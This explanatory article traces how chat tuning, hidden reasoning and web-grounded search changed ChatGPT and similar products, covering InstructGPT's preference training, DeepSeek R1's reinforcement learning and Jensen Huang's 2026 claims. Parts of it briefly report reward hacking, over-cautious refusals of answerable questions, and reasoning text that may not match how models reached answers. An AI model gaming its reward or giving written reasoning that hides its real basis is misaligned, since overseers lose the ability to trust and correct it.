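# Chat, reasoning and grounded answers: how three changes altered deployed AI and its commercial uptake

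## The three shifts and the terms needed to follow them

Between late 2022 and 2026, AI products for the general public changed in three ways. They gained a chat interface, so people could ask for things in ordinary language and follow up. The models behind them began to write out long reasoning, mostly hidden from the user, before answering. They also began to search for sources while reasoning and to base their answers on what they found. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, went through all three changes.

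On 16 March 2026, at Nvidia's annual GTC conference, the chip company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked why AI had surged in the previous two years and named three turning points (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). The first was ChatGPT, which started the era of generative AI, meaning software that produces new text or images. The second was OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and its successor o3, which could plan, split a problem into parts and ground their work on research. The third was Claude Code, a programming agent from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that reads files, writes code, tests it and tries again. Huang's largest claim was that o1 made generative AI "trustworthy and grounded on truth", and that this made ChatGPT take off.

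Huang's three turning points differ somewhat from the three changes above. He treats reasoning and grounding as one turning point, and his third is coding agents, which carry out work more than they answer questions.

Huang also sells the chips, and minutes later in the same speech he put orders for Nvidia's two newest chip lines at $1 trillion or more through 2027, against the $500 billion through 2026 that he had announced a year earlier. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the two figures cover different periods, so demand has not simply doubled. Fortune thought Nvidia had to address that day how long the boom in data centres could last and whether the company could keep its lead as the market moved from training models to running them. An account in which every answer takes more computation than before helps with both. In *Jensen in the Arena*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler admired the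 performance but noticed that Huang's narratives tend to shift with hindsight. Siegler also asked why Nvidia, if it had no worries about this market, had just struck a $20 billion deal with Groq, a start-up whose chips specialise in running models. Huang may still be right, since Nvidia sees demand for computing that few others can see, but these are reasons to check each part of his account separately.

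There are three of them:

1. Reasoning and grounding made answers reliable.
2. Reasoning and grounding multiplied the computation that AI products need.
3. Reasoning and grounding caused the growth in use.

Any of these claims could hold without the others. Answers might improve while people adopt a product for other reasons, such as because it is free or makes pictures. Computation might multiply with little gain in reliability. Huang did offer a mechanism for the rise in computation. He said o1 was only a little larger than earlier models but took in more text as context and produced more text as working. Whether this supports his estimate of a millionfold rise in computing demand over two years is a separate question. The claim about growth seems to fit poorly with o1's restricted launch. When OpenAI (2024) introduced o1-preview, the first public version of o1, only paying customers could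 use it, and ChatGPT subscribers were limited to 30 messages a week.

### Tokens, context and products

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on text. It produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is four characters or three-quarters of a word per token. Other languages often need more tokens to say the same thing. In an example from a University of New Mexico teaching page, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, splits a polite English request for a train ticket to Tokyo into 13 tokens and its French equivalent into 19, partly because it splits "voudrais" into three. GPT-5, a later model, needs 15 for the French.

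At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows:

p(next token | all the tokens so far)

The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such steps. According to GovTech Singapore's *Tokens*, the model has learned the statistical relationships between tokens. These steps don't check whether a statement is true. A wrong date in the right format can be a very good prediction, which is a simple way to understand hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

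"All the tokens so far" is the model's context: its instructions, the conversation, any documents the software has added, and the model's own output so far. Context has a limit, though it is now large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, for a model released in September 2026, gives a limit of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. By the rule of thumb, the total is nearly 800,000 English words. Information outside the context can affect an answer only through the effect it had on the model's settings during training.

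Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and it is the market Fortune was referring to. The model receives input tokens and can process many of them at once. It produces output tokens one at a time, which makes them slower and usually more expensive. In February 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025).

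Reasoning tokens, which a model writes for its own use before the answer, count as output, and OpenAI bills them that way. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, explains that these tokens take up room in the context even though developers cannot see them. In the guide's example of a conversation, the system carries the questions and answers forward from one step to the next and discards the reasoning. A web page that the model fetches counts as input, so a reasoning model that searches increases both input and output charges, which is roughly the mechanism Huang described.

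Huang's sentence blurs the distinction between a model and a product. A model is the trained network, and a product is what a company builds around it, including the chat window, standing instructions, a search engine, usage limits and a price. ChatGPT is a product that has run on many models, and one company's model can power another's product. What surrounds the model can also change results. When OpenAI (2025) published test scores for o3 with web browsing, it warned that outside developers might not reproduce them exactly, because ChatGPT and the company's service for developers used different search engines. Huang credits o1, a model, with the rise of ChatGPT, a product in which most people were using other models.

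### One question, four systems

Suppose someone types the names of two drugs and then asks, "Which of these two drugs was approved first, and why?" The question is about 13 tokens long. Each of the four simplified types of system below handles it differently.

A model trained only to continue text treats the question as the start of a document. It may well produce an answer, but it may also produce a second question or a list of options marked A to D, since many documents with questions like this one are exams. To get an answer, the user has to guess what kind of document would contain it and write the beginning of that document.

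A chat model has been trained further on conversations and on people's rankings of replies, so it is likely to continue a user's message with an answer. The earlier exchange stays in the context, so the user can add "I meant in Europe" and get a revised reply. The model can also question a premise. At ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI (2022) gave the example of a request to describe Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, a sibling model built to follow single instructions, replied that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

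For the drug question, though, the chat model has only its training to draw on. It will probably get both approval dates right if many texts mention them, but if one drug is obscure, it may give a date that only looks right. At the launch, OpenAI warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and said that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. The drug question is ambiguous because a drug can win approval in different countries, and for different diseases, in different years. The order of writing also causes trouble. If the model begins its reply by naming one drug, it has given an answer before writing out any comparison of the dates, and its explanation then has to fit that answer.

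A reasoning model can make the comparison before it answers. In tokens that the user does not see, it might write out each drug's likely approval date in the United States and in Europe, then that the order differs between the two and that the answer should state which regulator it means. It might try an explanation, such as an earlier start to the trials, and drop it when it conflicts with something written a few lines before. OpenAI trained o1 to try different strategies and recognise mistakes in this way. The extra tokens cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. This matters less in mathematics, where the problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, but if the model has the two approval dates wrong, comparing them carefully still gives a wrong answer.

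A reasoning model that can search can look up the dates. It sends a query, reads the regulator's page on the first drug, finds that the page on the second covers a later approval for a different disease, and searches again. OpenAI described o3 as working this way, looking at results and trying new searches if it needs more information. The dates are then in the model's context, and its reply can link to the pages they came from. This is a grounded answer, meaning that its statements rest on identified sources, which the user can check.

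A grounded answer can still be wrong, because the source may be wrong, or the model may misread it or choose a poor one. Explaining why one company's drug arrived before another's is harder than identifying which came first. A regulator's record gives the dates but probably not the reasons. Unless another source gives them, that part of the reply is the model's own inference, even if it sits in a paragraph full of links.

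### The order of events

These are the releases that matter most for the sequence:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview, running on a model from its GPT-3.5 series.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft (2023) opens a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat function.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini.
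- 31 October 2024: ChatGPT gains web search with links to sources. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) dates its extension to all logged-in users to 16 December.
- December 2024: Google releases Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports.
- 2 February 2025: OpenAI releases a product of the same name, built on a version of o3.
- 24 February 2025: Anthropic announces Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, together with Claude Code.
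- 16 April 2025: OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini, its first reasoning models able to use every tool in ChatGPT, including web search.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).
- 17 November 2026: OpenAI releases two GPT-6.2 models, Astra for professional use and Sol for routine tasks, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* the company promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

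Reasoning models spread quickly. When Anthropic released its first, five months after o1-preview, Willison listed others from OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Among the big model families, he found only Mistral's and Meta's without one.

Grounded answers reached the public before reasoning models did. The new Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model, drew on web results and, by Microsoft's account, cited all its sources, launched 19 months before o1-preview. OpenAI listed web browsing among the useful ChatGPT features that o1-preview lacked, and suggested that the older GPT-4o would serve better for many common purposes for the time being. *Introducing deep research* (2025) presented OpenAI's deep research product as a way to bridge the gap between o1's skill at technical problems and everyday tasks that require gathering information online. Huang's remark about a model that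 could ground itself on research is therefore wrong for o1 as it launched, but it fits o3 much better. Huang mentioned o3 alongside o1, and the most charitable reading is that he was using "o1" as shorthand for the whole line.

In early 2025, reasoning and search began to work well together. The rival Deep Research products allow a rough comparison, since Google's ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a standard model, and OpenAI's on a reasoning model. In *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, Platformer's reviewer gave both the same request and thought OpenAI's report far better. Google's ran to about 2,000 words and was shallower throughout. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on one reviewer and one request, and the two systems differed in more than reasoning. A plausible cause is that OpenAI had trained its system on hard browsing tasks by reinforcement learning,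 which rewards a model for successful attempts. The system learned to plan a search, back out of dead ends and react to what it found. With o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI brought searching during reasoning into ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

The combination of reasoning and search reached ChatGPT users in stages. Deep research began with subscribers to the Pro plan, at up to 100 queries a month. Free users got o4-mini, through a button marked "Think", on 16 April 2025, and five deep research queries a month from 24 April. If the combination drove ChatGPT's growth among the general public, the effect should appear after those dates rather than in the autumn of 2024, when o1 appeared.

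## How a text predictor became a chat assistant

OpenAI released GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and could write stories, translate and answer questions. Getting it to do these things on request took some skill, because it only continued text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, instead wrote similar prompts about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

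Developers often got round the problem by putting a few solved examples above the real question, which researchers call few-shot prompting. Even OpenAI's staff had trouble finding good wording. A footnote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the opening text that would best get GPT-3 to follow instructions.

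Their paper describes a training method that made most of this coaxing unnecessary. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT, and ten months later it used nearly the same method for ChatGPT.

### Training on human preferences

The method starts with an already trained GPT-3 and some examples for it to imitate. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote the replies they would want to see to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote some of the prompts themselves, and others came from customers using the Playground, a web page where developers could try OpenAI's models. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict the written replies token by token, the same kind of training as its original training but on better examples.

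Next, the contractors ranked replies that models had written. For each of about 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine replies in order. A ranking of four replies gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, the score. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

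loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × E[ log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, "better" and "worse" are the two replies in a pair as the contractor ranked them, and r is the score. E is an average over the comparison data, and the division stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as one with six. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that a contractor will prefer the first reply.

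Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If the contractor chose A, the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the contractor chose B, the difference becomes −1, the loss rises to about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same losses. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other replies, and it reflects these contractors' preferences rather than truth.

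In the last step, reinforcement learning, nobody writes or ranks anything. The model gets one of about 31,000 customer prompts and writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The quantity to maximise is:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β × log( p_new(y | x) / p_demo(y | x) ) ] + γ × E[ log p_new(z) ]

Here y is the reply, p_new is its probability under the model in training, and p_demo is its probability under the model that had learned only from the written demonstrations. If the new model has become 20 times as likely to give a reply, the natural logarithm of p_new/p_demo is about 3. The penalty is β times that logarithm. With β set to 0.1 for easy arithmetic, the penalty is 0.3, so a reply that scores 1.0 counts as only 0.7. If the probability hasn't changed, there is no penalty.

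The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgments. Without it, training could produce odd replies that score well but that no contractor would like. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting z, text from GPT-3's original training data. The researchers added it because they found that reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.

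OpenAI said all this took less than 2% of the computation and data used to train GPT-3. It suggested that the method mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting.

### What the contractors preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested the result on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors chose between replies from different models. The main measure was how often contractors preferred each model's replies to those of a common baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations.

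Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the smaller model did what they asked.

The researchers checked two possible sources of bias in this test. Customers had written the prompts for an early InstructGPT, which might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the comparison with prompts written for GPT-3 and got much the same result. The contractors might also have taught the model their own tastes, but a second group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. A harder problem is that the evaluators hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. They also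 agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The kind of prompt also matters. Nearly 46% of the customer prompts that OpenAI sorted asked for writing, and about 12% were open questions of fact. Models that OpenAI tuned on public collections of academic language tasks lost to InstructGPT in almost four out of five comparisons, probably because those collections contain a lot of question answering and classification but little of what customers asked for.

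The results on truthfulness are more mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT's replies included invented information 21% of the time and GPT-3's 41%. The larger InstructGPT models also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored slightly below an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. Contractors still preferred its replies to those of a model more than a hundred times larger, which shows that people can prefer a model that isn't more truthful.

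When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it explained why the model's wrong answers were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning at that time had "no source of truth" to reward, and training for more caution made the model refuse questions it could answer. Demonstrations also cause trouble, because a contractor who knows a fact writes it down confidently, and the model learns to write confidently whether or not it has learned the fact. OpenAI partly blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on trainers' preference for long answers that looked thorough.

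### From instructions to conversation

In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each exercise consisted of one prompt and one reply. For ChatGPT, OpenAI needed examples of whole conversations. Its trainers wrote them by playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI also converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue and added it. To collect rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. The reward could then reflect how well a reply fitted the conversation so far.

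A chat model is still a text predictor, and the text it continues is the transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant. The model retains nothing between messages, so the software around it saves every message with a label for who wrote it. When the user sends a new message, the software joins the standing instructions, the saved conversation and the new message into one long text, with special markers between the turns, and sends it to the model. The model continues the text from the point where the assistant's next turn begins and stops when it produces the marker for the end of a turn.

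The amount of text the model has to process therefore grows with each turn. If every question is 50 tokens long and every answer 200, the model takes in 50 tokens for the first question, 300 for the second and 550 for the third. Over ten questions it takes in 11,750 tokens, of which the user typed 500. When the transcript no longer fits in the context, the software has to cut or shorten it.

People can ask a poorly worded question and still get a useful answer by following up or correcting the model. A correction changes only the context, not the model's parameters, so the model may well repeat the mistake in a new conversation.

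OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT includes a conversation in which the model asks for clarification. A user pastes in some code and says only that it doesn't work. ChatGPT asks what the code should do and whether this is all of it. The user replies that it is only part, that an error never surfaces, and that something may be wrong with the "channel", which passes messages between parts of a program. ChatGPT then suggests that the problem may be that the channel is never closed. The conversation goes as it should, but the diagnosis is wrong because the second instruction in the user's code already arranges for the program to close the channel.

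### Most of the technology was already available

Developers could use models much like ChatGPT's well before 30 November 2022. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 since 2020 through its API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, as AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported, and by then it counted tens of thousands of developers on the service. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the API's default.

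Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT, who said little of it was new. Jan Leike, who led work on making models do what users want, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests didn't differ much from theirs, but it was easier to use and better at working out what people meant. Liam Fedus, a researcher, thought the added conversations had made a big difference. Leike said they didn't know why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

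No outside developer had a hit with OpenAI's models before ChatGPT, although Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) that he had rather expected someone else to build it first. It's hard to conclude much from this, because OpenAI's own rules stood in the way for at least part of the time the models were available. An answer in *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says that open-ended conversational AI isn't allowed because users might become attached to it, misuse it or rely on it for medical or legal advice. In September 2021, NDTV reported, OpenAI told the developer Jason Rohrer that it was cutting off Samantha, a companion chatbot he had built on GPT-3. Developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications until 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT came out, according to the change log in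 the company's *Usage policies*.

Other companies' chatbots make a better comparison:

- **LaMDA.** Google announced this dialogue model in 2021 but let only small groups try a limited version in 2022. Most people who had heard of it knew it from the story of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed it was sentient.
- **BlenderBot 3.** Meta opened this chatbot to the American public in August 2022. It was free and could search the web. Much of the coverage was about the rude things it said, some of them about Meta's chief executive.
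- **Galactica.** Meta released this model, trained on scientific papers, in November 2022 and soon took it offline. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), it had generated false research.

The Verge reports that OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft developer conference earlier in 2022 and that hardly anyone noticed.

### The launch

OpenAI's staff didn't expect much from ChatGPT either. About 50 friends and relatives had tried the prototype, and Fedus remembered roughly a tenth of them using it daily. The team had considered narrower products for meetings, writing or coding. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, is quoted on Lenny Distilled as saying that whenever the team tested these, people wanted to use them for other things. He also called chat the simplest thing to ship at the time.

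In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August and had planned to build the chatbot on it. People inside the company had got used to GPT-4 and feared that nobody would care about a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. Altman thought releasing GPT-4 and the chat window together would be too much of a shock, so he preferred to release the chat window first with the weaker model.

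In an OpenAI podcast (2025), research chief Mark Chen recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had asked ChatGPT ten hard questions the night before its launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. OpenAI released it anyway. According to The Verge, most employees guessed in an internal poll that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. It passed a million within five days.

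These memories of a hectic few weeks don't agree on everything. Fedus and a colleague told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, two weeks before the end of November. Altman remembers making the decision himself, probably after Thanksgiving. But all the accounts agree that the reception surprised the company, so it's unlikely that anyone there had seen a leap in the model's abilities and was waiting for the public to discover it.

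### Tuning, free access and the chat window

Nobody ran an experiment to separate the causes, so any estimate of how much each one contributed is partly guesswork. But the comparisons above rule out some simple explanations.

Tuning was probably necessary. At an event recorded in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), Altman called the original GPT-3 "terrible at chat", but said that people loved talking to it in the Playground anyway. Without tuning, the public would have had to write requests as half-finished documents, and would surely have lost patience. But tuned models had been on the API for ten months without any comparable excitement, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

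OpenAI had not pitched any of its earlier language models to the public. ChatGPT was free, which opened it to a general audience, and Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT* counts the lack of a waiting list among the accidental decisions that shaped its history. People who saw a screenshot on Twitter could try it a minute later, which probably explains much of its rapid growth. Free access wasn't enough by itself, since BlenderBot 3 was also free but people didn't enjoy using it.

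The chat window's effect is the hardest to judge, since LaMDA and BlenderBot were also built for conversation. Most likely, it made a well-tuned model more useful by letting users recover from bad answers. If a reply has a 50% chance of being good, a user who can object and try again is more likely to end up with something useful than one who gets a single reply. This works best for writing and brainstorming, where users can judge the result themselves, and badly for facts they don't know.

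The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT was the first product to offer all three to the general public. Reliability seems to have contributed little. Schulman told Heaven that the team's biggest worry before the launch was the model's tendency to make things up, and that in limited tests it was only "a bit more factual" than other models. Two years later The Verge still found ChatGPT factually unreliable and added that this "hasn't mattered". Jensen Huang's claim that trustworthy answers made ChatGPT take off therefore cannot be true of its initial growth, though it may be true of later growth.

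### What the first ChatGPT lacked

OpenAI followed GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in March 2023 and has since replaced GPT-4 several times. But better models alone would not have removed two limits in how the first ChatGPT worked.

The model did little intermediate work before it answered. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Fedus told The Verge. To multiply 487 by 362, for example, it had to write the first digits of 176,294 before working out the sums they depend on. Users could ask it to show its steps, and the intermediate results then became part of the context and often helped. But the model couldn't work through a problem privately before replying, and OpenAI had trained it to write replies that people liked. Later reasoning models also learned from rewards for answers that software could check.

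The first ChatGPT also could not look up sources, so if a user asked for references, it could only write text that resembled them. The Verge traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, an OpenAI tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers from what it found. The team took the idea of a conversational interface from WebGPT but launched ChatGPT without the search.

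## How models are trained to reason before answering

In 2022 researchers found that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps first. They got models to do this by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt or by adding "Let's think step by step". Both methods are called chain-of-thought prompting. When o1 came out, Willison (2024) described it in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as a specialised extension of this technique.

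### Why writing out steps helps

To calculate 487 × 362, a model can first write 487 × 300 = 146,100, then 487 × 60 = 29,220, then 487 × 2 = 974. With these products in its context, it only has to add them. Without the written steps, the model usually fails because it passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token, however hard the question is, and this limits the calculation it can do per token. Writing more tokens gives the model more passes, and each pass can use the text already written.

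*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They can solve a long problem only by leaving themselves useful notes. The model depends on its notes in the same way, because only the text carries over from one token to the next. Real systems store some internal results to save time, but the model could recompute these from the text. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that, at least for certain constructions, accumulating tokens increases what a model can compute.

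They argue that reasoning tokens hold the state of a computation and need not explain it. Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that needs the earlier numbers to calculate the next one can write them down as it goes, but the list doesn't reveal the formula. The program could also add ten to each number when writing it down and subtract ten when reading it back. Its notes would then begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and an outsider would misread them, though the program would work just as well.

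These examples show that a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produces its answer, but not how often this happens in real models. For that, Levy and colleagues rely on other people's experiments. Some found that models left out factors that had influenced their answers, and others that models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately. Levy and colleagues also allow that training on so much human writing may incline models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. So a reader can check whether the written reasoning supports the answer, but can't assume that the model reached the answer that way.

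### Learning from checkable answers

Prompting can only bring out steps that a model is already likely to write. One improvement is to train it on worked solutions by people, but these are slow to collect and often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded correct answers instead and published its method. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero is simpler because DeepSeek gave it no examples of reasoning.

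DeepSeek started from its own DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text predictor with 671 billion parameters, and repeated four steps:

1. **Sample.** The software puts a question into a template that asks for reasoning first and an answer second, with markers around each. The model writes 16 responses, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random.
2. **Score.** A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. There is also a reward for using the markers properly, but nothing scores the quality of the reasoning.
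3. **Compare.** The software works out how much better or worse each response did than the rest of its group.
4. **Update.** Training makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model writes eight responses and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, leaving aside the reward for markers, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. A correct response has more effect when it is rarer. Its advantage would be +2.65 if only one of the eight were correct, and +0.38 if seven were.

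When all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The numerator and the standard deviation are then both zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and the software has to treat the advantage as zero. The model learns nothing about correctness from that group. This is common with hard questions. If the model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail about 85% of the time. Training therefore depends on a supply of questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

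The quantity that the update tries to increase is, for each question:

group average of min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × D

A is the advantage, and ρ is the response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the version that generated it. If A is positive, raising ρ raises the total. The clip function limits how much one response can add to the total. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, ε was 10, so this contribution stopped growing once a response had become 11 times as likely, which is a loose limit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could end up far from where it began.

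This method is crude in that it gives every token in a successful response the same advantage, even those in mistakes the model later corrected. Over enough responses, though, habits that appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones become more common. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses in total.

DeepSeek calls the algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO). OpenAI trained InstructGPT with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which normally needs a second large network to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. That reward is hard to predict when the model may change its approach halfway through. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares each response's reward with the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in its preprint version, compares the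 two algorithms on mathematics problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is probably that it needs less computation and less tuning.

The choice of questions matters as much as the algorithm. DeepSeek's reasoning set included about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to score answers to reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such scoring during long training, a problem known as reward hacking.

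A fixed answer key is harder to exploit, but it gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. This weakness bears on Jensen Huang's use of the word "trustworthy". On a question with four options, a blind guess earns the reward a quarter of the time.

### What happened to R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero throughout training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a number. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both final figures are well above the average for human competitors.

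The responses also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens of reasoning to thousands. DeepSeek did not reward length, but training probably favoured longer attempts because they were more often correct. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. The old limit had presumably been cutting off some attempts before they reached an answer.

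At one point R1-Zero began to use "wait" much more often when it rechecked its work. In one response it stopped partway through its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign of the model's "self-evolution", because nobody had taught it to reconsider.

That description is slightly overstated, because the preprint's appendix says that DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including a lot of written reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained many answers by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't include these on purpose. *Select and Improve* (2026) offers a less dramatic account of such changes. In its experiments, small models could already reason in more than one way, and reinforcement learning taught them which way to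 use for which problem. A style of reasoning became more common when there were more problems that suited it. R1-Zero's use of "wait" may have spread in the same way, as a habit from human text that reinforcement learning happened to reward.

### Making R1 readable

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one line of reasoning. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

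DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then ran reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, adding a reward that rose with the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered the model's scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read.

In the next stage, the model wrote many candidate responses. DeepSeek kept good ones and mixed them with material on writing and other general tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, reports about 800,000 examples in this set. DeepSeek trained the model to imitate them, then finished with another round of reinforcement learning that covered reasoning, helpfulness and safety.

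Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. The figures are percentages:

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Following exact instructions (IF-Eval) | Preferred replies (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
| R1 Dev1 | Conversational examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 17.8 |
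| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 28.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of selected responses | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 24.9 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 30.1 |

The first batch of examples made the model much better at following instructions but a good deal worse at mathematics. The next stage recovered most of that loss. By the end, R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero at AIME problems, but people liked its replies much more. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, R1 scored about 30%, roughly the same as R1-Zero.

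DeepSeek also trained several smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning. This is called distillation, and it matters for the dispute below.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI published much less. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1 to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that trains the model to use its chain of thought productively. The company said the process was highly data-efficient and published two charts showing that accuracy rises smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at the time of answering. It also said it could not train user preferences or compliance with its policies into the raw reasoning, because it wanted to be able to monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble.

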